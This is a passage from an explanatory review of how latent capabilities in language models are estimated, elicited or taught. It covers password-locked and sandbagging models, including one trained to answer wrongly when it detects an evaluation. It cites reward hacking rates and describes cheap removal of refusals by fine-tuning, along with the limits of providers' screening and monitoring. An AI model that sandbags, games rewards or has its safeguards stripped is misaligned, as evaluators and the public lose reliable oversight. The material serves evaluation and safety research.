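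*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates even lower probabilities, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. It uses toy models of one to four layers and estimates how often a particular token would be the model's top choice over random inputs. The method divides one very rare event into a series of more common ones. It keeps the internal states that come closest to producing the token, varies them and selects the closest again. It then multiplies the shares that passed each stage to get the estimate.

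Some older methods, which search through input text, often found no example and returned an estimate of zero. The new method's estimates were usually closer to the truth than those of the strongest alternative, which tends to overestimate. But the alternative did better when the scoring heavily penalised underestimates, so someone checking for a catastrophic behaviour might reasonably prefer it.

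Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues apply the same idea with query-only access in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026). They searched for prompts that make a model write at excessive length by repeatedly keeping the prompts that produced the longest responses and varying them. The search took as few as 200 queries and worked on ten open-weight models and on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their probability estimates apply to artificial prompts that the method generates, so they don't indicate how often real users would see the behaviour.

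The search works because response length can increase gradually, so the searcher can see from a slightly longer response that a prompt is getting closer to the goal. A check after each step gives similar feedback in the 20-step example. A flat refusal may give no such feedback, and the study did not test whether the method can find hidden skills.

### What the provider can still change

The provider can respond while someone is searching. If it limits each account to 100 queries a day, the 20,000 queries in the example would take more than six months. It can also look for accounts that send the same request thousands of times and close them. If it changes the system prompt or replaces the model, inputs the person spent months refining may stop working. Limits on single accounts are less effective against a group that controls many accounts.

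*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tracks misbehaviour across releases. The researchers took past ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they repeated the count on real traffic. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward, which they predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies and found in 35.2. A provider that keeps monitoring its model can discover such an error and correct the model. The study covers four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, so a model may be current for only a few months.

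However, average rates are a poor way to catch one determined person. The researchers aimed to detect new kinds of misbehaviour that occur in at least about 3 of every 100,000 replies, and they excluded API traffic. If one person sent 20,000 queries and succeeded 20 times, those successes would not show up among a billion other queries. To find that person, the provider would have to examine individual accounts or unusual queries. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in live traffic, as a warning that some query is close to working.

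A provider can't take back answers it has already given, and users can train other models on them. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, found that training a second model on a protected model's outputs can close about 40% of the second model's gap to an unrestricted frontier model on hazardous chemistry tasks. The provider's other controls weaken if it also sells fine-tuning, and they no longer restrict anyone who obtains the weights through theft or a later release.

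## How cheaply can someone who can train the model bring out an unused skill?

A better prompt helps only in the conversations that include it. Training that makes a choice more probable does so for everyone who later uses the model, even if they had no part in the training.

In the 20-step example, suppose training raises the probability of the right strategy at each step from 0.001 to 0.99. The chance of finishing the whole task in one attempt then rises from 10^−60 to 0.99^20, or about 82%. A user who can check every step gains too, because the task now takes about 20 queries on average instead of 20,000. But training that only half works can leave a long task out of reach:

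| Probability of the right strategy at each step | Chance of finishing all 20 steps in one attempt |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10^−60 |
| 0.1 | 10^−20 |
| 0.5 | about one in a million |
| 0.9 | 12% |
| 0.99 | 82% |
| 0.999 | 98% |

A user who can recognise a finished task needs about eight attempts at 0.9, which is hardly an obstacle, but about a million at 0.5.

Going from 0.001 to 0.99 multiplies the odds at each step by about 100,000. Training can produce very large increases like this. In Clay and colleagues' film-dialogue task, training with rewards multiplied one model's odds by nearly 28,000, but it did much less for a model that started with fewer successes. Demonstrations, which are example requests paired with good responses, avoid this problem because the model doesn't have to produce a success before it can learn from one.

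*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning as changing a model's outputs quickly but its internal representations slowly. For some time after training has suppressed a skill, the model may therefore still have most of what it needs to perform it, which is also a reason to expect the skill to come back easily. The experiments used imitation training on a narrowed range of data, so the account may not apply to skills suppressed by reinforcement learning.

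### Locking a skill behind a password

Nobody has a full list of a real model's unused skills, so it is hard to tell whether training has brought out all of a skill or only part of it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by deliberately hiding skills, training models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. One programming model with seven billion weights wrote code like a model with one billion weights unless it saw the password. The team then tried to restore the model's full performance by further training without the password, using its score with the password to measure how much there was to recover.

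On tasks with long answers (programming, mathematics and explaining mistakes in code), a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, required a few hundred. The researchers suggest that the difference arises because a written solution contains far more information than a single letter.

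Models trained on 512 demonstrations from just one locked subject usually did about as well across all the locked subjects as models trained on demonstrations from the full range. This held even when each subject had its own password, although those models were less thoroughly locked to begin with. A model locked on both programming and mathematics also improved on both after training on one. Demonstrations from a subject that had not been locked were much less effective.

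In the 20-step example, if training on one step also raises the probability of the right strategy at other steps, good examples of a few steps might be enough. Otherwise, someone would need good examples of all 20.

Poor demonstrations gave worse results. Training on demonstrations from Llama-7B, a weaker model, made the locked models better than Llama-7B but often left them far below their own hidden level, however many demonstrations they received. Even correct demonstrations didn't fully recover the skill of explaining mistakes in code, apparently because the locked model couldn't imitate that style of answer well. Demonstrations taken from the model's own unlocked behaviour closed the gap. So the method is least reliable when a model's hidden skill exceeds anything its trainer can demonstrate, which is also the case that would worry an evaluator most.

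Someone without good demonstrations may still be able to recognise a right answer. The team tested this by generating answers, grading up to 32,000 of them and training on the better ones. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining mistakes, but only when the locked model was already right often enough. In mathematics, the locked model imitated a one-billion-weight model so weak that there were few correct answers to reinforce. The method didn't work at all on a model locked into producing random tokens. GRPO has the same limit when every attempt in a group fails. The difficulty of bringing out an unused skill therefore depends heavily on whether anyone can supply examples of it.

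These results may apply less well to skills that ordinary training has suppressed. The locks were superficial, since the team added them to finished models with a modest amount of fine-tuning, and they worked by a simple switch. The models had also just practised the hidden skills. To check whether the first limitation mattered, the team built tiny models, with 18 million weights, that had the lock from the start of their training. These took two to four times as much data to unlock, which was still not much. The second limitation is harder to dismiss, because a skill that a model picked up in passing from its pre-training text might be much less prominent than one it had just practised.

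### Harder locks

Hofstätter and colleagues made the test harder in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Some of their models had only a password lock, while others were also "circuit-broken", or trained to divert the internal activity that the hidden skill depends on. On multiple-choice questions, prompting and fine-tuning both brought out the hidden skill, but adding steering vectors did not. When the hidden skill was writing code, only fine-tuning worked.

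*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) partly overturned the earlier conclusion about steering. On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, a different kind of edit to the models' internal activity recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions without changing the weights. Fine-tuning recovered about as much. On the locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, the new edit recovered 94% for one, 99% for another and 44% for a third.

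They also tried the edit on a small model that had no password but had learned through reinforcement learning to answer wrongly when a question appeared to be part of an evaluation. The model got 85% of questions right without such a cue and 4% with one, and the edit closed nearly all of that gap. This setup is closer to how a skill might go unused in practice, because the cue varied in wording and the model had to recognize its meaning. The edit failed on the circuit-broken model, which did not go back to writing coherent text.

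The method needs a record of the model's internal activity while it is using the skill. The researchers got this record from the password-locked models by using the password, but an outsider who had never seen the skill in use would need another way to get it. The edit also requires the weights, and *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026), another paper on such edits, points out that anyone with weight access can already bring out hidden skills by fine-tuning. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* describes fine-tuning on a few correct demonstrations as the most widely adopted method for doing this. For someone with open weights, internal edits are therefore mostly a fallback for when good demonstrations are scarce.

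### How small a change is enough

Fewer than ten demonstrations can change the behaviour of a model with billions of weights, which suggests that the change to the weights might be small. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway et al., 2025) measured this by training a limited number of randomly chosen weights and comparing the result with full fine-tuning. Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original model and the fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Performance followed an S-shaped logistic curve as the number of trained weights grew. The pattern held across several kinds of task and families of model, including reasoning models.

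This points to skills that were already there, because 100 weights can hold very little information. At 16 bits each, they hold at most 200 bytes, about as much as a sentence or two of English. That is enough to select among a model's existing habits but far too little to teach it mathematics. The 95% figure is weaker evidence, since 10,000 weights could hold 20 kilobytes, or several pages of text. A later paper, *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), measures in bits instead of weights how much a model absorbs from its training data.

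*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a test for behaviours that a model shows only in unusual circumstances. The researchers built five pairs of models. One model in each pair had a bad habit, such as leaving out obvious risks, that appeared only when the prompt suggested that nobody would review the response. The other had no such habit. The researchers tried ten ways of prompting the models and could not tell the two in a pair apart. They then trained both on 450 blatant examples of the habit while updating 5% of the weights. In every pair, the model with the hidden habit came to show it more strongly than the other model did.

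Kane and colleagues got a similar result on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from 2026 whose habits nobody had deliberately planted. Earlier researchers had run a large search for prompts that make the model misbehave. They found some that led it to falsely claim it had run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained just 5% of an adapter's weights on examples of each behaviour, then compared the effect with that of training the whole adapter. The restricted training produced 64% of the full effect for false claims about running code, and no effect for the other two behaviours.

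With the whole adapter, however, the model learned all three behaviours. One that a large search had never found took only 100 training steps to instil, so quick success with ordinary fine-tuning doesn't prove that a model had the behaviour beforehand. These behaviours are also habits more than skills, since any capable language model can write an angry reply. To someone who wants to misuse a model, it may not matter whether training revived a behaviour or created it, as long as it took little effort. The difference matters more for a skill that depends on knowledge, because a few hundred examples may not supply that knowledge.

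### Removing refusals

The unused skills that worry governments most are those behind refusals. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured what happens to these when someone removes a model's safeguards. The toolkit comes from the safety organisation FAR.AI. It scores a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" as

accuracy × compliance.

Accuracy is the share of right answers on a multiple-choice test of biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are harmless but stand in for dangerous knowledge. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests that the model answers. The "safety gap" is how much a model's score changes when someone removes its safeguards.

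The team fine-tuned models from the Llama 3 family on just 51 harmful requests with compliant responses. Before the training, most of the models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests. Afterwards, compliance reached as much as 95%. Accuracy barely changed, ranging from about 55% for the model with one billion weights to about 85% for the one with 405 billion. A model with 85% accuracy scores about 0.04 at 5% compliance and 0.81 at 95%, while a model with 55% accuracy scores only 0.52 at 95% compliance. The gap between scores before and after training widened with size in both Llama 3 and a second family, Qwen 2.5, because larger models were more accurate, while refusals had kept all the scores about equally low before training.

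The steady accuracy is good evidence that the model had skills it wasn't selecting. The researchers measured accuracy by checking which of the four answer letters the model gave the highest probability, so even a model that would have refused to write an answer got a score. This showed that the knowledge was in the weights before the training began and didn't come from the 51 examples.

The score is only a proxy for danger. No public benchmark pairs realistic requests about weapons with expert answers, and publishing one would be hazardous, so the toolkit combines two tests that use different questions. If a model is worse at dangerous problems than at harmless ones in the same field, the score will be too high. Multiplying compliance by accuracy also assumes that the two are unrelated, but a model might comply most readily with the requests it handles worst. A model that picked letters at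 random but never refused would score 0.25. A multiple-choice test can't show whether a model could guide someone through weeks of laboratory work.

Fine-tuning also lowered the quality of the models' responses to harmless trivia questions, usually by 10 to 30 percentage points, though the drop was smaller for larger models. A second method, which edits the weights directly and needs no training, increased compliance without this loss.

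More recent results suggest that refusals have not become much harder to remove. In *Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center, Tech Against Terrorism reported asking 27 models for help with terrorism. Someone had stripped the safeguards from two of the models, and those two complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of requests were refused outright.

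### What the training costs

Training a model to bring out an unused skill takes data, computing power, expertise and the hardware to run the model, and each sets a separate limit. Someone may have plenty of one and none of another, so a single sum of money describes these requirements poorly.

The data someone needs depends on what they want from the training. To remove refusals, they need tens of examples of a model complying, which don't have to teach the model anything difficult. To bring a specialised skill up to its hidden level, they may need good demonstrations of that skill, and Greenblatt and colleagues' results with Llama-7B show that quantity does not make up for quality. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that it is unclear how much of a bottleneck obtaining training data is. It is probably a small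 bottleneck for removing refusals and a larger one for expert work in a field where few people publish their methods.

Computing power for training at this scale is cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment that undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat, a model with 70 billion weights, for less than $200. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Updating very few weights, as Donoway and colleagues did, does not reduce the cost in proportion, because training still runs the whole network on every example.

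Developers can try to increase the amount of training needed to bring out the skill. Casper and colleagues report that the best methods for making a finished model resist tampering withstand several hundred training steps when outside teams test them, although their inventors often report far more. Changes made earlier in development hold up better. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a study in which filtering text about biological hazards out of the pre-training data made a model more than ten times as resistant to tampering as methods applied afterwards did.

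*DETER* (2026) goes further by suppressing a subject during pre-training. In a model with about one billion weights, restoring normal performance on medical text took about 20 times as much fine-tuning as it did when that text had only been filtered out. The amount of fine-tuning needed also grew more than fivefold from the smallest model tested to the largest. An unlearning method applied after pre-training did little better than filtering at any size. These gains are real, but they start from a small amount of fine-tuning. If restoring a filtered skill cost $20, a twentyfold increase would raise that to $400, which would stop an individual with little money more often than a funded group. The deterrent could become more serious if the trend continued to much larger models.

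The expertise needed varies with the method. Training a model to imitate a few demonstrations is routine work for a machine-learning engineer, but reinforcement learning is harder. Greenblatt and colleagues, who are professional researchers, had difficulty getting one standard form of it to work. Only one person has to succeed, though, because others can download the modified model. Casper and colleagues note that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and *Guardrails Under Test* reports that such models circulate on the same public sites as the originals. Someone who downloads one may still need subject expertise to judge whether its answers are right.

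For the largest models, hardware is the main obstacle. The Safety Gap Toolkit could not fine-tune the Llama model with 405 billion weights on a machine with eight H100s, the Nvidia chips then common in data centres, so the team wrote separate software that worked on a compressed copy. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, and the download is about 1.56 terabytes, according to the news site Forkast. Just holding those weights would take 20 H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and training needs more memory than that.

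Without training, the user pays for extra queries every time they use the skill, whereas they pay for training only once. In the 20-step example, the trained model needs about a thousandth as many queries as the original, even when the user can check every step. The more expensive a model is to run, the more its user saves by training it first.

*Guardrails Under Test* calls the size of Kimi K3 "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property". Someone with enough hardware could remove the model's safeguards once and sell access to the result, so that users would avoid both the hardware cost and the refusals. The commentary reports that people have removed the safeguards from the previous model, Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights. When Moonshot published K3's weights in July 2026, nobody outside the company could say how well its safeguards would hold. Removing the safeguards from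 a model this large can also make it less capable.

### When the provider runs the training

Fine-tuning access removes the hardware problem, but it also lets the provider see the customer's examples before training on them.

Early fine-tuning services made little use of this advantage. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes how researchers removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than $0.20. The resulting model complied with a wide range of harmful requests, including for malware and hate speech. The brief concludes that such services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones.

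*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) uses the same result to argue against restricting open weights, since the danger extends to any model that a company offers for fine-tuning. *MAIAM* agrees that the problem isn't limited to open weights, but calls removal "far cheaper and irreversible" once the weights are public. The recorded prices don't support "far cheaper", since removal cost $0.20 through a fine-tuning service and $200 with open weights. However, the two experiments used different models, and the $0.20 customer didn't have to rent or buy hardware. The argument about irreversibility is stronger, because a provider can close a loophole in its service, and OpenAI can now refuse the same ten examples.

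Providers now reject some training data. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer trying to fine-tune GPT-4.1 mini quotes a notice that OpenAI's moderation system had rejected the training file because too many examples broke the company's usage policies. The customer reported the same result with the other GPT-4.1 models and every version of GPT-4o, but said that GPT-3.5 accepted the identical file. The customer also insisted that the data was clean and that OpenAI's own content checker had flagged none of it. One complaint can't show how well the screening works. But if the account is accurate, the same person with the same data could fine-tune one of OpenAI's models and not another, and the screening may have refused a harmless project.

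Screening also has a limit that better software may not remove. *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) showed that a provider cannot reliably prevent misuse if it judges training examples and responses only one at a time. Some customers also weaken a model's safeguards unintentionally. The Safety Gap Toolkit includes sets of harmless training examples because earlier research had found that even fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model more compliant.

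For a customer with fine-tuning access, the outcome of the 20-step task can therefore depend on whether the provider accepts the training file. The chance of success per attempt might be 82% if the provider accepts it, but remains 10^−60 if the provider refuses. Even after accepting the file, the provider hosts the customised model, so it can test the model before switching it on, monitor how the customer uses it and delete it.

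## When does training bring out a skill, and when does it teach a new one?

Enough training could teach a model almost any skill, so a definition of "capability" that includes whatever training can reach would include nearly everything. The definition therefore has to distinguish bringing out a skill the model already has from teaching it a new one. Testing the model before training can't tell them apart, because the model in the 20-step example would score no better than one that knew nothing about the task and guessed among 1,000 equally likely strategies.

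A few training examples may be enough for the first model, because it only has to learn which of its existing strategies people want. The second has to learn the right strategy for each step from the examples.

### Counting the bits that training adds

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, by Elizabeth Donoway and colleagues, measures the difference between bringing out a skill and teaching a new one. It uses Excess Description Length (EDL), the amount of useful information, in bits, that a model absorbs from its training examples.

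If a model gives the correct answer a probability *p*, its loss on that example is −log₂ *p* bits. The loss is 1 bit if the probability is one half, and about 10 bits if it is 0.001. The loss is also the length of the message needed to tell someone the answer, if the sender and receiver have the same model and use an efficient code based on its probabilities.

Suppose Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, but only Alice has the answers. She uses the model's predictions to encode the first answer and sends it to Bob. The message is short if the model gave that answer a high probability. Both then train their copies on the answer in the same way, and Alice uses the updated model to encode the second answer. They repeat this for each remaining answer. By the end, Bob has all the answers and can produce the same trained model as Alice. The total length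 of her messages measures how much information the answers contained for this model.

Not all of that information was useful, because even the trained model can't predict new answers perfectly. EDL therefore subtracts the final model's average loss on new questions of the same kind, once for each training example:

EDL = Σ (from *i* = 1 to *n*) [loss of model *i*−1 on example *i* − final test loss].

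Here *n* is the number of examples, and model *i*−1 is the model after training on the first *i*−1 of them, so it has not yet seen example *i*. Measuring the final loss on new questions keeps memorisation from counting towards the total. If the answers are random, a model can memorise them all without getting better at new questions, and its expected EDL is zero.

Suppose two models each start training with a loss of 10 bits and end at 0.1, which corresponds to a 93% chance of the correct answer. If the first model's loss stays at 10 for five examples and then drops to 0.1, its EDL is 5 × 9.9, or about 50 bits, and further examples add almost nothing. If the second model's loss falls steadily over 10,000 examples, it averages 4.95 bits above its final value, and the EDL is about 49,500 bits. Although both models start and finish with the same loss, the first absorbs about six bytes, roughly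 one short word, while the second absorbs about six kilobytes, or two to three pages of text.

### Choosing a rule or collecting facts

Donoway and colleagues use simplified cases to show how different kinds of learning affect EDL. In one, a single example is enough to identify the correct rule. Suppose a model has eight rules for answering a type of question and considers them equally likely. If each rule gives a different answer to the first example, the model assigns the correct answer a probability of one eighth, which is a loss of 3 bits. Learning that answer eliminates the other seven rules, and if the remaining rule is always right, the EDL stays at 3 bits however many examples follow. Those 3 bits improve the model's answers to every later question. This is the simplest form of elicitation, because the model already had the rule.

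Other tasks consist of many separate facts, and learning one doesn't help with the rest. Suppose there are 100 facts, each example shows one at random, and the model's loss on a fact is 10 bits until it has seen it and zero afterwards. It needs about 520 examples on average to see every fact, because more and more of the examples are repeats. With *K* facts worth Δ bits each, the expected EDL after *n* examples is roughly

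EDL ≈ *K*Δ · [1 − (1 + *n*/*K*) · e^(−*n*/*K*)].

The total levels off at *K*Δ, or 1,000 bits here. The amount absorbed per example rises and then falls, peaking at about 1.8 examples per fact. It starts low because a model that has seen only a few of the facts still fails most new questions. The next table compares this case with the invented model that needed only five examples. Each row is a separate training run.

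| Examples in the training set | Bits per example if five are enough | Bits per example with 100 facts to collect |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| 180 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 1.0 |

The bits absorbed per example fall as the training set grows if training elicits a skill, but they can rise at first if it teaches a new one. A single low EDL is weak evidence, because the model may have hardly learned anything yet. This is why the fact-collecting model has absorbed only about 18 bits in total after 20 examples, less than the other model's 50. An evaluator therefore has to compare the EDL with the improvement in performance, preferably for several sizes of training set.

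Learning the answer format can make this comparison misleading. If every training answer begins with "The answer is", a model picks up the phrase within a few examples, and its loss drops before it has learned anything about finding the answer. The bits per example may then fall at first, as they would with elicitation, and rise only when the model starts to learn the task. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself, or teaching the format beforehand.

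### Limits of the measure

Skills that few inputs require barely affect EDL. If a skill saves 10 bits on one question in 10,000, it adds only about 0.001 bits per example to the expected improvement. An evaluator who measured EDL on ordinary conversations could therefore miss a dangerous skill. Testing only on questions that need the skill would avoid this, but the result would then depend on which questions the evaluator chose.

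The result also depends on the training method. If the trainer makes each change to the weights ten times smaller, the model improves more slowly and predicts more of the examples poorly along the way. Inefficient training could therefore make an existing skill look newly taught, so comparisons between models or tasks make sense only if the training method stays the same. The theory also covers only training on example answers, so it can't directly settle how much reinforcement learning adds to a model's mathematical skills.

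The strongest evidence that EDL tracks a real difference comes from experiments in a companion study, which Donoway and colleagues summarise. Across models with 1 to 14 billion weights, the bits absorbed per token fell steadily with more data when training elicited a skill, but rose at first when it taught a new one. The researchers also taught a model a skill in advance, such as multiplication written with the usual operator. A later task that would have counted as teaching then behaved like elicitation, and the measured information thresholds fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. Since the task was the same, the difference came from what the model already knew.

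### Leaving the information out

The opposite experiment is to keep a subject out of a model's training from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material related to biological weapons. To filter the text, they used a list of technical terms that another language model had drawn up from 24,453 documents on the subject. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of documents in the main part of pre-training and 9% in a shorter final phase. In the final phase, a weaker filter passed the flagged documents to a classifier, kept those it judged harmless, and removed about 5% of documents. The researchers trained all the models on the same total amount of text and found no loss of unrelated skills.

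The researchers tested the models' knowledge with questions about weapons-related biology that is harmless in itself. The original test had four options per question, and always choosing the longest one was right 46% of the time. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

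The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on text about the removed subject. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this training, over ten times what models with safeguards added after pre-training withstood.

Training on unrelated text distinguished suppressed knowledge from absent knowledge more clearly. General Wikipedia articles quickly restored the knowledge in models that had learned the subject and then been trained to suppress it, but made no difference to the filtered models. The articles could hardly have taught the answers, so the suppressed models must still have held them.

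The filtered models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it. The researchers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to help write 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. The filter had removed facts but not the ability to read a scientific text and apply it, so only part of the skill was absent. Someone with query-only access could supply that part by pasting in the right document. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the document could also read it without the model, so the model might add little.

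Another of their experiments shows why a higher score doesn't always mean new knowledge. The team had a language model write false versions of the biology documents, hoping that training on them would make the true facts harder to learn. Instead, fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. False documents shouldn't teach true answers, so the researchers suspect that familiarity with the subject helped the models exploit clues in the questions. An evaluator who saw only the higher scores might have concluded that the models already had the knowledge.

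Filtering toxic text out of the training data has not reliably stopped models from producing it or trying to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for propensities, which a model can have without any specific knowledge. Casper and colleagues make a similar distinction in their review of the research. Filtering out an entire field of science seems to give durable protection, while filtering out a narrow topic does not. One attempt on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss was ineffective. They leave open whether filtering could work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

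### Putting the information back

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing power for one of these 10,000-step runs costs about $50, if the person already has suitable training text. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be the harder part. The documents and test questions they used, which also cover other fields, cost their creators more than $200,000. They think collecting good data for an attack could require experts and cost tens of thousands of dollars, hundreds of times as much as the computing power.

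Filtering offers much less protection when the data is easy to get. Maiwald and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on protein sequences instead of text, leaving all viral proteins out of the data for some of them. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral sequences, especially at larger sizes, but about as good as before on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance for $80 or less, even in the largest model. This took about three to six times as much computing power for the model with 3 billion weights as for the one with 650 million. But the sequences came from a public database, so an attacker could easily find them.

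How thoroughly the training data is filtered matters too. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text token by token instead of discarding whole documents. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, then scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. An unfiltered model would need only about 1/7,000 of the training compute to match the token-filtered model on medical text, and about 1/30 to match a document-filtered one.

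The factor of 7,000 shows how little medicine the model learned from the remaining text, not how much work it takes to reverse the filtering, since an attacker can supply medical text directly. Rathi and Radford tested reversal separately and found that absent knowledge was harder to restore than suppressed knowledge, though the difference was small after ordinary document filtering. The token-filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens to recover as a model that had learned medicine and then been trained to suppress it, while the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many.

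The absolute amounts of training text were also small in *DETER*, the study that suppressed medical knowledge during pre-training. A document-filtered model with about a billion weights caught up with an unfiltered one on medical papers after training on 100,000 tokens, about as much text as a novel. The actively suppressed model needed 2.09 million tokens, 0.01% of the amount used in its pre-training.

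A novel's worth of papers can cover only a small part of medicine, so the filtered model probably had not learned everything it had missed. The unfiltered model had learned from educational web pages, with no extra training on medical papers, so the filtered model may have caught up partly by learning how such papers are written. This is the same problem as format learning. The suppressed model still trailed the filtered one on medical questions at the end of the experiment, well after it had caught up with the unfiltered model in predicting the text of papers.

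In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that the absence of information from a model does not by itself guarantee that the model will relearn it slowly, though their tests on the *Deep Ignorance* models covered only short training runs.

### Facts a model half knows

In these experiments, knowledge was either present or removed, but a model's knowledge can also be weak. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, measured how much weak knowledge helps a model learn. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 800 codes from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of medical signs and symptoms in which ataxia, for example, has the code HP:0001251. Before training, the model got only 2.8% of the codes right when it always chose the most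 probable token. The researchers also sampled 50 answers for each term and counted its code as latent knowledge if at least one answer was correct.

| What the model knew before training | Average passes through the data before it learned the fact |
|---|---|
| Correct in at least 10% of samples | 1.0 |
| Correct at least once, but in under 10% of samples | 3.4 |
| Never correct in 50 samples | 11.4 |

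After 20 passes, the model had learned 98% of the facts it had latent knowledge of and 70% of the others. Latent knowledge still predicted faster learning after the researchers adjusted for how often the terms and codes appeared in published papers and how many diseases the catalogue linked to each term. This suggests that latent knowledge wasn't only a sign that a fact was common in medical writing.

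Whether a fact counts as latent or absent depends partly on the number of samples. If the model gives a correct code 1% of the time, it has a 61% chance of never doing so in 50 attempts. So some of the facts in the bottom row were probably latent too, and more sampling would have moved them up. In these results, the amount of training a fact needs changes gradually, with no obvious point where elicitation ends and teaching begins.

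Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi also tested whether training on some facts brings out others. They trained the model on 400 codes from a second catalogue, the Gene Ontology, and tested it on others that were not in the training data. Of 379 such codes that the model had previously got wrong, it got only 5.8% right at some point during training. It did so more often for codes of which it had latent knowledge. In the password-locked models, by contrast, training on one locked subject usually restored the others.

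Improvement on material outside the training data can be a useful sign of elicitation, especially for arbitrary facts. Nobody can work out one catalogue code from another unless the codes follow a pattern, so if a model gives a correct code that was not in the training data, it probably knew the code before training. The sign is less reliable for a skill like multiplication, because a model that has just learned the method can also apply it to new numbers.

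### A line or a cost curve

The evidence fits a gradual range in how much training a skill needs better than a sharp line between bringing out a skill and teaching a new one. Weak knowledge speeds up learning to varying degrees, and teaching a model one skill can let a trainer bring out another that the model would otherwise have had to learn. Many real skills also combine abilities a model already has with knowledge it lacks. The filtered biology models lacked certain facts but could still read papers, follow arguments and answer questions. Training them on biology brings out those abilities and supplies the missing facts at the same time.

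The price of computing power is a poor guide to where a skill lies on this curve. Restoring the missing viral proteins cost at most $80, which is within the range of recorded prices for removing refusals, even though the models that refused already had the knowledge in their weights. The comparison is rough because the models are of different kinds, but it suggests that teaching a skill can be as cheap as eliciting one.

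Bringing out a skill and teaching one differ more clearly in how much the trainer must know or have beforehand. A trainer who wants to bring out a skill needs enough examples to show the model what they want, and those examples can leave out most of what the skill involves. Teaching a skill requires data that contains the missing knowledge, or a way to recognise the right answer when the model happens to find it.

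Suppose 19 steps of the 20-step task need strategies the model already has, while the last depends on a fact missing from its weights. Training on examples of the 19 steps could raise the chance of success at each to 99%, and the chance of completing all 19 to 83%. If the model must guess the missing fact from 1,000 equally likely possibilities, its chance of finishing the task is about 0.08%. Someone who can recognise a finished task would need about 1,200 attempts on average, and could then train the model on the successful one. Someone who can't recognise success gains nothing from further attempts, however much computing power they have. A person who already knows the fact can add it to the training data or put it in the prompt.

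## Should "capability" be defined relative to who can modify the model?

Two people with the same model can get opposite results on the 20-step task if only one of them knows the missing fact. One description is that the model has the same capability in both cases and the people differ in what they know. Another is that the model can do the task for one person but not the other.

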